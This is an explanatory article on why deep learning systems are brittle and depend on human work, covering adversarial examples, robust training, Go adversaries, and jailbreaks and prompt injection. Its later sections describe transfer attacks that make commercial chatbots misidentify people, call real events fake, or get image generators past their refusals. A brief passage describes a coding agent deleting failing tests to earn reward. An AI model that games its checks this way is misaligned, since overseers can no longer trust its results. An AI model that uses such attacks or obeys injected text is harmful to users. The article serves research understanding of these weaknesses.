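# Brittleness of deep learning systems and their dependence on human-supported pipelines

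## What brittleness and human support mean

In deep learning, engineers build software by using examples to set the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in a mathematical function called a neural network, instead of writing out the rules for a task. Deep networks sort photographs, transcribe speech, steer cars and produce the text of chatbots. Critics have long complained that these networks are brittle, meaning that they do well on a test and then fail when something small changes, and that their performance depends on a great deal of human labour, much of it out of sight. Some critics cite both problems to argue that claims of rapid AI progress go well beyond what the systems can do.

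### Training and testing

To build a network that labels photographs, engineers collect photographs and people attach the right label to each. The network's adjustable numbers, its weights, start out random. A training program feeds in a photograph and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. For each weight, the program then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After millions of such steps, the network labels most of the training photographs correctly. The book chapter *Machine learning as minimization of errors* accordingly treats learning as the reduction of some measure of error.

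A network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs, so low error on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore set some labelled photographs aside before training and score the finished network on those. Papers report the share it gets right on this held-out set, or test set, as its accuracy. If the test set is a random sample of *n* photographs from some source, like the sample in an opinion poll, and the network's true failure rate on that source is *p*, the measured failure rate will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 10,000 test photographs and a failure rate of 5%, that is about 0.2 percentage points.

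The calculation holds only for new cases from the same source as the test set. A poll of Ohio voters is weak evidence about Texas voters, and a test on scans from one hospital doesn't guarantee the same performance on scans from another hospital's scanner. Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that engineers almost always draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training set, while some or many of the situations a system meets in real use will differ from that collection. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The formula above has no term for it, so a larger test set from the old source reduces the sampling error but doesn't account for the shift.

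A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns from text by the same procedure. In the first phase, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word) in passages from web pages, books and computer code. Nobody has to label these passages, because the actual next word serves as the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word. A model at this stage can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then tune it by training it further on answers that people have written, on preference data (human judgements of which of two outputs is better), and on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. The same-source assumption is harder to apply here. Pretraining text covers so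 much that few requests are entirely unlike it, but nobody can specify the source of the questions that users will ask next year.

### "Brittle" before deep learning

Before the word "brittle" was applied to deep learning, AI researchers in the 1980s used it to describe expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules that people had typed in. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that hardly any of these programs had the common sense of an ordinary person, and that this made them "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

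His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Within its intended use, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death.

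Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named two limits on large software: it was brittle when it met problems its builders had not foreseen, and it took a lot of labour to build. Critics of deep learning today pair much the same two limits. Lenat and colleagues illustrated brittleness with a medical rule: if the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule can fail when the patient lies. A builder can add an exception for subjects that people lie about, but then has to list those subjects by hand and revise the list as social attitudes change. Their remedy was to enter general knowledge about the world into one enormous database, Cyc, from which a program could derive the exceptions itself. From stored facts about communication and memory, for example, Cyc would infer that the rule could also fail if the patient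 misunderstood the question or misremembered the answer. They doubted that machine learning could replace the work of entering this knowledge, because learning programs had trouble scaling up without a large stock of knowledge to start from. Five years into the project, Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, argued that it might conclude in another five, but work on it continued for decades.

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tried to avoid brittleness through learning. His classifier systems also consisted of if–then rules, but the program generated them. Each condition was a short string such as 1#1, in which # matches either digit. Rules that led to a reward gained strength and passed part of the gain back to the rules that had fired before them, while a genetic algorithm created new rules by recombining strong ones. In 1986, Holland and his co-authors wrote that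 these mechanisms made learning possible without the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems" (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*). Forrest and Mitchell (2016) trace the idea to Holland's interest in how adaptive systems prosper amid "perpetual novelty" and credit his method with anticipating much of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Bull and Kovacs report that the full design rarely behaved as Holland had envisaged, and that interest waned until simpler versions appeared in the 1990s.

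So learning was introduced as a cure for brittleness. Deep learning later applied it at a scale unavailable to Lenat or Holland, but by 2020 Lohn could cite articles in *Nature*, *Wired* and *Forbes* that called AI brittle. The failures were now of a different kind. An expert system failed where its authors had left something out, and someone who read the rules could in principle find the gap. A deep network's weights are learned in training, and reading them rarely shows where the network will fail, so engineers mostly find out by testing.

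### Lohn's challenge to the charge

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, approached brittleness through certification, the process by which regulators approve equipment for aircraft, cars and power plants. He took brittleness to imply that a system works well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and argued that neither is clearly true of deep networks.

Lohn compared the accuracy of image classifiers with the failure rates that safety engineers tolerate. One general industrial standard has four levels for equipment that runs only on demand, from roughly one failure in ten uses to one in ten thousand. The best image classifiers of 2020 scored in the upper 80s of percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or in the upper 90s if any of five guesses could count. Lohn matched that to the lowest of the four levels. Continuous use is far more demanding. A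 classifier that handles ten images a second makes 36 million decisions in a thousand hours, so even aviation's most lenient target, one failure per thousand hours, would require an accuracy of 0.99999997. The most lenient target for cars is a thousand times stricter. The ImageNet scores also came from test images drawn from the same source as the training images.

This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to certify a network, but a harsh reading of "functions well". Lohn acknowledged that ImageNet classifiers already outperformed people. The targets also apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts if they include backups or a person who can step in. For example, a car won't necessarily crash because one video frame among thousands is mislabelled.

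In the second half, Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths each. He then ran five existing networks on them without retraining. Many of the accuracy curves sloped down gradually, though some dropped more suddenly. Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above random guessing. Every network lost more accuracy from many small, scattered patches than from one large patch that hid the same area.

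Lohn's results have several limitations. He did not test people on the same images, and in an earlier comparison that he cites, by Geirhos and colleagues, people did better than networks on most kinds of degradation. He used a milder range for two types of noise because they impaired the networks more than they impaired people. An average over a thousand photographs can also change gradually even if the network's answer on each one flips abruptly, provided the flips occur at different strengths of degradation. The networks date from 2014 to 2016, and developers have since moved to much larger models trained on far more data. Lohn also left out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause an error, because he considers them largely a security matter. He argues that people don't call cars brittle just because someone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid.

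His other evidence does include a comparison with people. The developers of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, had tested both it and human transcribers on several kinds of recording. The figures are word error rates, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly.

| Recording | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clean read speech | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
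| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn concluded that the system was less robust than people but that its decline was gradual and of comparable size. The table can also be read less favorably, since the machine's error rate quadrupled between clean speech and real background noise, while the human rate doubled. Lohn also noted that the training data may have contained similar accents and noise, so the loss on unfamiliar speech could be greater.

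### The definition used here, and what it leaves out

Here, brittleness means a large loss of performance under a change that leaves the task the same or that a competent person would handle easily. This definition requires comparing performance before and after the change, and knowing roughly how people cope with the same change. Unlike Lohn's, it sets no absolute standard for good performance and does not require a sharp point at which performance collapses. By this test, Deep Speech 2 was brittle to background noise. Its performance fell by about 16 percentage points, while that of human transcribers fell by 6. On the Indian-accented recordings, the system's performance fell by about 18 points and people's by 16, so most of that loss seems to come from difficult material. How large a loss must be to count as brittleness is a judgement, and a reasonable person would set different thresholds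 for a photo album and a braking system.

Brittleness is a large drop in accuracy when the inputs change, which is different from a high error rate. A classifier that gets 70% of sharp photographs right and 69% of blurred ones is poor, but blur hardly affects it. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 97% on sharp photographs to 40% on blurred ones is brittle, though it may be the better choice for someone whose photographs are always sharp.

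Inconsistency between identical runs is also not brittleness, because no change in the input causes it. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a question asked ten times in exactly the same words may get seven right answers and three wrong ones.

A system is overconfident when its stated certainty exceeds its accuracy. A program that attaches 99% confidence to a set of diagnoses is overconfident if only 80% of them are correct, whether or not it copes well with new hospitals. McCarthy's use of "brittle" also covered this fault, in his remark about programs that do not recognise their limitations. Distinguishing overconfidence from brittleness is useful because a brittle system that flags unfamiliar inputs can hand them to a person. MYCIN did something similar when it replied "unrecognized response" to bacteria missing from its database, but it gave no warning in the cholera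 case.

A system can also perform well in pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, if developers reward a programming agent whenever a set of software tests passes, the agent may learn to delete the tests that fail. The agent remains skilled, but its training rewarded the wrong behavior, and the problem would appear even on familiar inputs.

### Human-supported pipelines

A human-supported pipeline is the chain of human work that a system's performance depends on. Before training, people take the photographs, write the text, decide what to include and label it. During training, they write example answers, compare and grade outputs, and find errors, and engineers use the results to adjust the network. After release, people monitor the system, correct its output and take over when it cannot proceed. Annotation, which means labelling, rating or correcting data, can happen at any stage.

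Human support also differs in whether it has to be repeated. People labelled ImageNet once, and a network trained on their labels can sort a billion photographs without further help from them. MYCIN, however, needed a person every time it was used. McCarthy observed that it did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some, and in the cholera case he expected the physician to see that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. A score for MYCIN in use therefore partly measured the doctor's judgment.

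Wider use spreads the human time built into a system over more uses, but doesn't by itself reduce the average help each use needs. If *F* is the human time built into the system, *N* the number of times people use it and *c* the average human time each use still requires, then the human time per use is *F*/*N* + *c*. Suppose labellers spend a million hours on a system that is used a billion times, and one use in a hundred needs a minute of someone's help. Labelling then accounts for 3.6 seconds per use and help for 0.6 seconds. At ten billion uses, labelling falls to 0.36 seconds per use, while help stays at 0.6 seconds unless the system comes to need less of it.

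Work before and during training is mostly built in, and work after release mostly continues, but there are exceptions. Built-in knowledge goes out of date. Doctors identified Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium only after work on MYCIN had ended, so someone would have had to add them. Some of the experts McCarthy asked thought the program was fit for sale only if its database could be kept current. Continuing work can also become built-in work when developers train the next version of a model on corrections that people made to the last one.

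Continuing support can also make up for brittleness, and safety engineers count on it. The car industry's standard, as Lohn describes it, grades a possible fault by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could keep control. When the situation is common and the injuries could be fatal, a fault is rated B if the driver can easily control it, but D, the most demanding rating, if the driver can hardly control it. A driver-assistance system can therefore use a less dependable network, because an alert person is holding the wheel. In Lohn's counterexample, the car has no steering wheel and its passenger is asleep, so the software has to decide whether to swerve, however unfamiliar the road looks.

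## Inputs designed to make a system fail

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. Lohn did not include them in his tests, though other researchers have written thousands of papers about them. His tests applied blur and noise to each photograph without regard to the network, whereas an attacker works out which alteration will most harm a particular network's performance.

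A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the usual laboratory problem, an attacker may change every number in the photograph, but none by more than 8 steps, which researchers write as 8/255. For larger photographs they often use 4/255. If *δ* is the list of changes, the rule is ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖*δ*‖∞ means the largest single change. Without such a limit, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, and the network would be right to answer "dog".

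The limit is a rough stand-in for whether a changed input looks the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe withstanding changes within the limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A network that does so could still fail on a rotated photograph or one with a sticker in it.

### The discovery

By 2004, researchers had shown how to get spam past a filter that had learned to recognise it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in deep image classifiers. They searched for the small change to a photograph that would most increase a network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network mislabel the photograph. The same change could also cause errors in a second network that had learned from different photographs. This result was more surprising,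 because a change prepared for one network should seldom work on another if each has its own random blind spots.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker didn't need a long search. The calculation used in training to find which way to move each weight also works for each input value. Moving every input value once, by the same small amount and in whichever direction raised the loss, was usually enough to make the system fail.

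The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, changing pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white. That is far more than 8/255, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily after the change. A type of network that misread about 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another network misclassified 87.15% of altered small colour photographs. Because the networks were overconfident, low confidence scores would have given an operator very little warning of these errors.

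### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to the way a classifier adds up its inputs. Suppose a classifier must choose between "cat" and "dog" from a photograph 224 pixels square. Each pixel has three colour values, so the photograph has 150,528 input values, which the program scales to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score *s*. Its confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of 2.94 means 95% confidence.

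Now an attacker changes every input value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The change goes down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so every one of them lowers the score. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score drops from 2.94 to −2.96, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 95% to 5%.

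If the same values were changed by the same amount in random directions, the effects on the score would mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the score would typically move by about 0.015, and the confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The planned shift grows in proportion to the number of input values, but the random one grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as images get larger. A network can therefore lose accuracy gradually under random noise, as several of Lohn's did, and still fail under a planned change of the same size.

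The sum above describes a linear classifier, which only weighs its inputs and adds them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. A deep network is more complicated, but engineers build it largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as a sign that the whole network was close enough to linear for the same argument to hold.

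There is evidence against the linear account. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, which means that they act as one weighted sum for images in one small region and as a slightly different sum in the next. If the account is read strictly, a photograph and its attacked version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not. The path from one to the other also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper treats the assumption as falsified, which seems right for the strict version. A looser version could still be correct, because the small shifts will still mostly add up if the sums on either side of a boundary have similar weights. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used controlled experiments and identified linearity as one major cause among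 several, along with the geometry of the categories and the requirement that a classifier's probabilities sum to one.

### Patterns that people do not use

Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but this does not explain why a network gives any weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns help the network predict the label. Photographs contain what they call non-robust features, which are regularities that predict the label well but that people do not use and a tiny change can erase or reverse. Training adjusts a network to lower the loss, so if a faint texture predicts "dog" as well as the shape of the ears does, nothing in the procedure favours the ears.

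In their main experiment, they slightly altered training photographs until an existing network misclassified each one, then relabelled each photograph with the network's incorrect answer. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on an obvious dog. They then trained a new network on only these photographs, and it could still classify ordinary photographs with correct labels. The network could not have learned what cats look like from the visible dogs, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about cats.

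This also explains why some attacks work on more than one network. Two networks that learn from different photographs of the same things tend to learn the same faint regularities, so a change that reverses them will make both networks misclassify the image. Unlike shortcuts, which predict the answer only in the training data, these non-robust features keep predicting it in new photographs until someone tampers with them, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

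This account doesn't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some that make no direct use of such features and calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The patterns are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations prepared for several networks and found recognisable shapes, including a frog.

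If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most cases, making a network robust requires preventing it from using patterns that help on ordinary photographs, which should reduce its accuracy on them.

### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. In mathematical form, the developer looks for weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

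Here *x* is a training image, *y* its label, *f*θ the network, *L* the loss, *ε* the limit on the change, and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the defender, who looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

The training program takes a batch of images, searches for a harmful change to each one, usually in ten small steps, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It repeats the search for every batch so that the attacks still suit the network as its weights change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for such a training step at nine times that of an ordinary one. The program copies each altered image's label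 from the original instead of having a person label it, on the assumption that a small change cannot have made the label wrong.

An early version of adversarial training cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's confidence was still too high, averaging 81.4% when it was wrong. Training on random noise of the same size had little effect, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% in two trials. This fits the addition argument, since random changes mostly cancel out and so rarely produce difficult examples.

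The 17.9% came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, and an attack that takes many steps can find changes that a single step misses. Researchers therefore now report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within a stated limit on the size of the changes. Robust accuracy is always provisional because researchers may later find a stronger attack, which can only lower it.

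RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, one entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a more tailored attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The same method scored 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and RobustBench now lists it at 42.25%. A developer who tests a defence only against standard attacks can easily overestimate how robust it is.

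### The best results so far

After that correction, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024. The best published defence for one of the simplest problems in computer vision therefore fails on about a quarter of the images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the Bartoldson network first. The best result on CIFAR-100, 42.66%, dates from 2023. Progress may have stalled partly because the field has turned to language models, a shift that Rando and colleagues observe.

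Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect training images, it takes the form

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* stays. They translated that remainder into a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Even getting to human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetical operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors that were then current.

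The record network used a little over 10^21 operations, so the forecast extrapolates the curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes today's training methods. The forecast is decent evidence that scaling up current methods will not solve the problem soon, but much weaker evidence about the limit on performance.

They attribute the ceiling below 100% to some attacked images no longer showing what the label says. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to classify those images. The people did about 25 percentage points worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, they would have scored about 90.5% overall.

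The team judged 727 of the images invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In others, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, so the copied labels were wrong, and most of the people gave the same answer that had been counted as wrong for the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

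The sample was small, and its three members came from the authors' own laboratory, so they had a stake in the result. The correction also closes little of the gap, since it raises the human estimate by 6 points as well. It does show that the 8/255 limit is a poor measure of whether a picture looks unchanged to a person when the picture is tiny and the attack targets a robust network, because fooling such a network takes more visible changes. A careful person would also make some of the robust network's remaining mistakes.

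Papers on defences seldom report what the same network would have scored without the defence, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to miss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 adversarially trained networks. The last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, from an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

| Test images and limit | Networks | Mean accuracy, ordinary images | Mean robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary network |
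|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 |

About half of the 186 networks had no exact match, so Bunzel compared them with a related design or, in two cases, left them out. On CIFAR-100, only ten networks had an exact match, and the gap for those was 13.96 points. Only two networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

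The loss of accuracy looks worse when the robust network is compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right. Bartoldson and colleagues' network gets 93.68%, so it makes roughly 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably choose the ordinary classifier. We would also expect a loss of accuracy if attacks exploit patterns that help classify ordinary images, but the loss doesn't prove that they do, since adversarial training could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

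### Attacks on commercial systems in 2026

Commercial chatbots that read images are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though they are trained on vastly more data than the CIFAR-10 networks used in research. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and two other current models without access to their weights. They prepared the images on publicly available models, using methods about ten years old.

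The attack relies on the similarity between networks. Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that networks trained on similar data come to represent images in similar ways. An alteration that makes one photograph look like another to several public models therefore often has the same effect on a commercial model that the attacker cannot inspect.

The study gives success rates of 22% to 100% across six models, but the range comes from two sets of tests, neither of which included Claude Opus 4.6. In one set, the researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for one of the other nine. Grok 4.2 named the intended wrong person in 54.4% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2%. The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but that figure would also count any photograph that a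 model could not have identified even unaltered. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people in photographs, so this test did not apply to them.

The other set used ten explicit photographs. Three image generators refused every request to turn the originals into cartoons. After the researchers altered the photographs to resemble toys, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy. The cartoons still showed the explicit content.

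A smaller test did include Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, such as the Moon landing, and asked each of six models five times whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of answers, the lowest rate. GPT-5.4 did so in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, and a Gemini image model in 100%. These figures are rough because the test used only eight photographs, but several models were clearly wrong more often than not. The researchers also altered a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, described the drug as safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave the correct warning.

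The attack works less well on pictures with prominent text, because the models read the text. For the drug packet, the researchers had to raise the limit on changes to the picture from 8/255 to 32/255, which made the changes easier to see. Even smaller changes can be visible in a large, sharp picture. A long answer can also reveal the attack, as when Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and called them Air Jordans. The researchers chose their pictures by hand, although a real attacker would do the same and could test each picture in private first.

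### Whether small changes to pixels matter in practice

Critics have long objected that these attacks are unrealistic. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down instead of calculating invisible changes to a photograph. Zhang and colleagues concede that adversarial examples were mostly a curiosity for more than a decade, and that cruder methods often served an attacker just as well.

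They reply that people now use these models differently. When somebody on a social network asks a chatbot whether a photograph is authentic, they see the photograph too and assume that the model has seen the same thing. Unlike crude tampering, an invisible change gives them no reason to doubt the answer, and the model's reputation for honesty makes the false answer persuasive. Training a model to be honest doesn't prevent this, because the model is reporting what it has wrongly recognised.

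This answers the objection only when a person relies on a model's judgement of a picture that a stranger has supplied. The objection still stands for the car and the stop sign. Zhang and colleagues also describe such attacks "in the wild" as a future possibility, so their study shows that the attacks are possible but not how many people will attempt them. Lohn's brake-fluid comparison now looks weaker too, because a saboteur has to get to the car, whereas anyone can post a picture.

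### KataGo and the meaning of "superhuman"

In Go, an attacker may play any legal move, so there is no need for the limits placed on pixel changes in image attacks. KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This program learned by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

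The attacker won by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo failed to detect that a large ring-shaped group of its stones was about to be captured, rather than by playing Go well. This is brittleness in the sense used here, because a competent human player would see the danger. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to win with it unaided.

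Defences have only partly worked. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies: extra training on hand-built positions of the kind the attack exploits, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against an attacker newly trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

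KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so it trained mostly on positions that its own play tends to produce. Rings of stones were apparently too rare among those positions for it to learn to handle them. It had this weakness even though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and its training opponent was very strong.

Players call KataGo "superhuman" because of its results against people and programs that are trying to play good Go. Those results stand, and KataGo would still beat a world champion who had never heard of the ring. The word describes average performance against ordinary opponents, so a program can deserve it and still misread one kind of position that a club player would get right. This weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner, but it matters a great deal to anyone who would bet on KataGo against any opponent.

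No human champion has faced a comparable test, because nobody can play a vast number of games against a copy of a professional that never learns and keep the tactics that win. Such a test might reveal a similar weakness in people, though a human player who loses to the same trick twice usually works out what happened before playing again.

### Language models

Attacks on language models come in two main forms. A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model discloses private information or takes an action its user never authorised. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, but a prompt injection usually comes from a third party, so its victim may well be the user.

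Jailbreaks and prompt injections both loosely fit the definition of brittleness, because they can make a model fail where a person would not. A chemist who refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent would still refuse if the request were disguised, and a human assistant who finds "send me the company's passwords" in a stranger's email would not obey. Besides these hostile changes of wording, innocent ones can also cause failures.

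Rando and colleagues argue that research on such attacks is in a worse state than research on altered images ever was. They claim that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the full title they say that the field "is not making any progress", but in the text they warn more cautiously that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and two at ETH Zurich.

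An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range and the classifier gives the wrong label. No similar formula determines when a text is harmful, and non-experts struggle to judge whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. An altered image of a cat must still look like a cat, but a jailbreak can be any text, because the model should never produce harmful content whatever the input. Researchers therefore have no agreed small problem on which to compare their defences. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make the test pointless in image research.

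The problem is hard to solve partly because a program can change a pixel value slightly and calculate the effect on the loss, but cannot do the same with a word. Automated searches for text attacks tend to produce gibberish, so people still find better ones than programs do, whereas programs have long been better at finding attacks on images. Adversarial training depends on an automatic supply of near-worst cases. Without one, developers mostly train against known attacks, and the KataGo results suggest that this can leave a system vulnerable to new ones. Here too, the quality of a system depends on human work, in this case the ingenuity of the people who attack it before release.

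Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. These judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is useless, which overstates the danger. They can understate it when a defence filters outputs in much the same way as the judge, because the defence can then score almost perfectly while letting through whatever the judge would miss. Testers also have to measure helpfulness, since a model that refused every request would be safe but no help to users, and no single test of helpfulness exists. Developers change commercial models without notice, so earlier results may describe a version that is no longer available.

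The argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can often check directly whether an injection worked, for example by checking whether the model sent an email. Building a realistic test environment and searching it for the worst case remain hard.

They also set out several opposing views. One is that the old problem was only ever a simplified stand-in, which researchers studied because it was hard enough to drive progress and because any robust system would have to handle it. On this view, researchers have at last begun to study attacks as they really occur, and slow progress on a real problem may be worth more than fast progress on an artificial one. Rando and colleagues answer that if researchers cannot solve the limited version, they have little hope of solving the open-ended one. That doesn't quite follow, because a company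 can protect an actual product by means unavailable in the laboratory version, such as filters, monitoring, limits on what the model may do, and human approval of risky actions. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers have clearly protected users, but they object that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated and partly secret arrangement.

Another opposing view is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may well be true of the average attack, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks, and most models still produce harmful content under attack. Whether the average or the strongest attack matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, a casual user who tries once will probably fail. But if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone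 who tries 20 variations has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 100 has a chance of more than 99%.

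## Failure when real-world data differ from the training data

Most failures of deployed systems involve no attacker. Many come from distribution shift, which can happen when a hospital replaces its scanner, an app launches in another country or a new disease spreads.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a network reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Let *x* be a scan and *y* the correct answer, ill or well. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of scan and answer occurs at a hospital. It factors in two ways:

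*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often each kind of scan occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a patient with a given scan is ill. In the other version, *p*(*y*) is the share of patients who are ill, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes what scans look like for ill patients or for healthy ones. Researchers name a distribution shift after the part that changes.

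In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not. For example, the hospital may begin to X-ray more bedridden patients with a portable machine. Scans of people lying down become common, but the correct reading of any given scan stays the same. The network may still fail, because training fitted it only to the kinds of scan that were common at the time.

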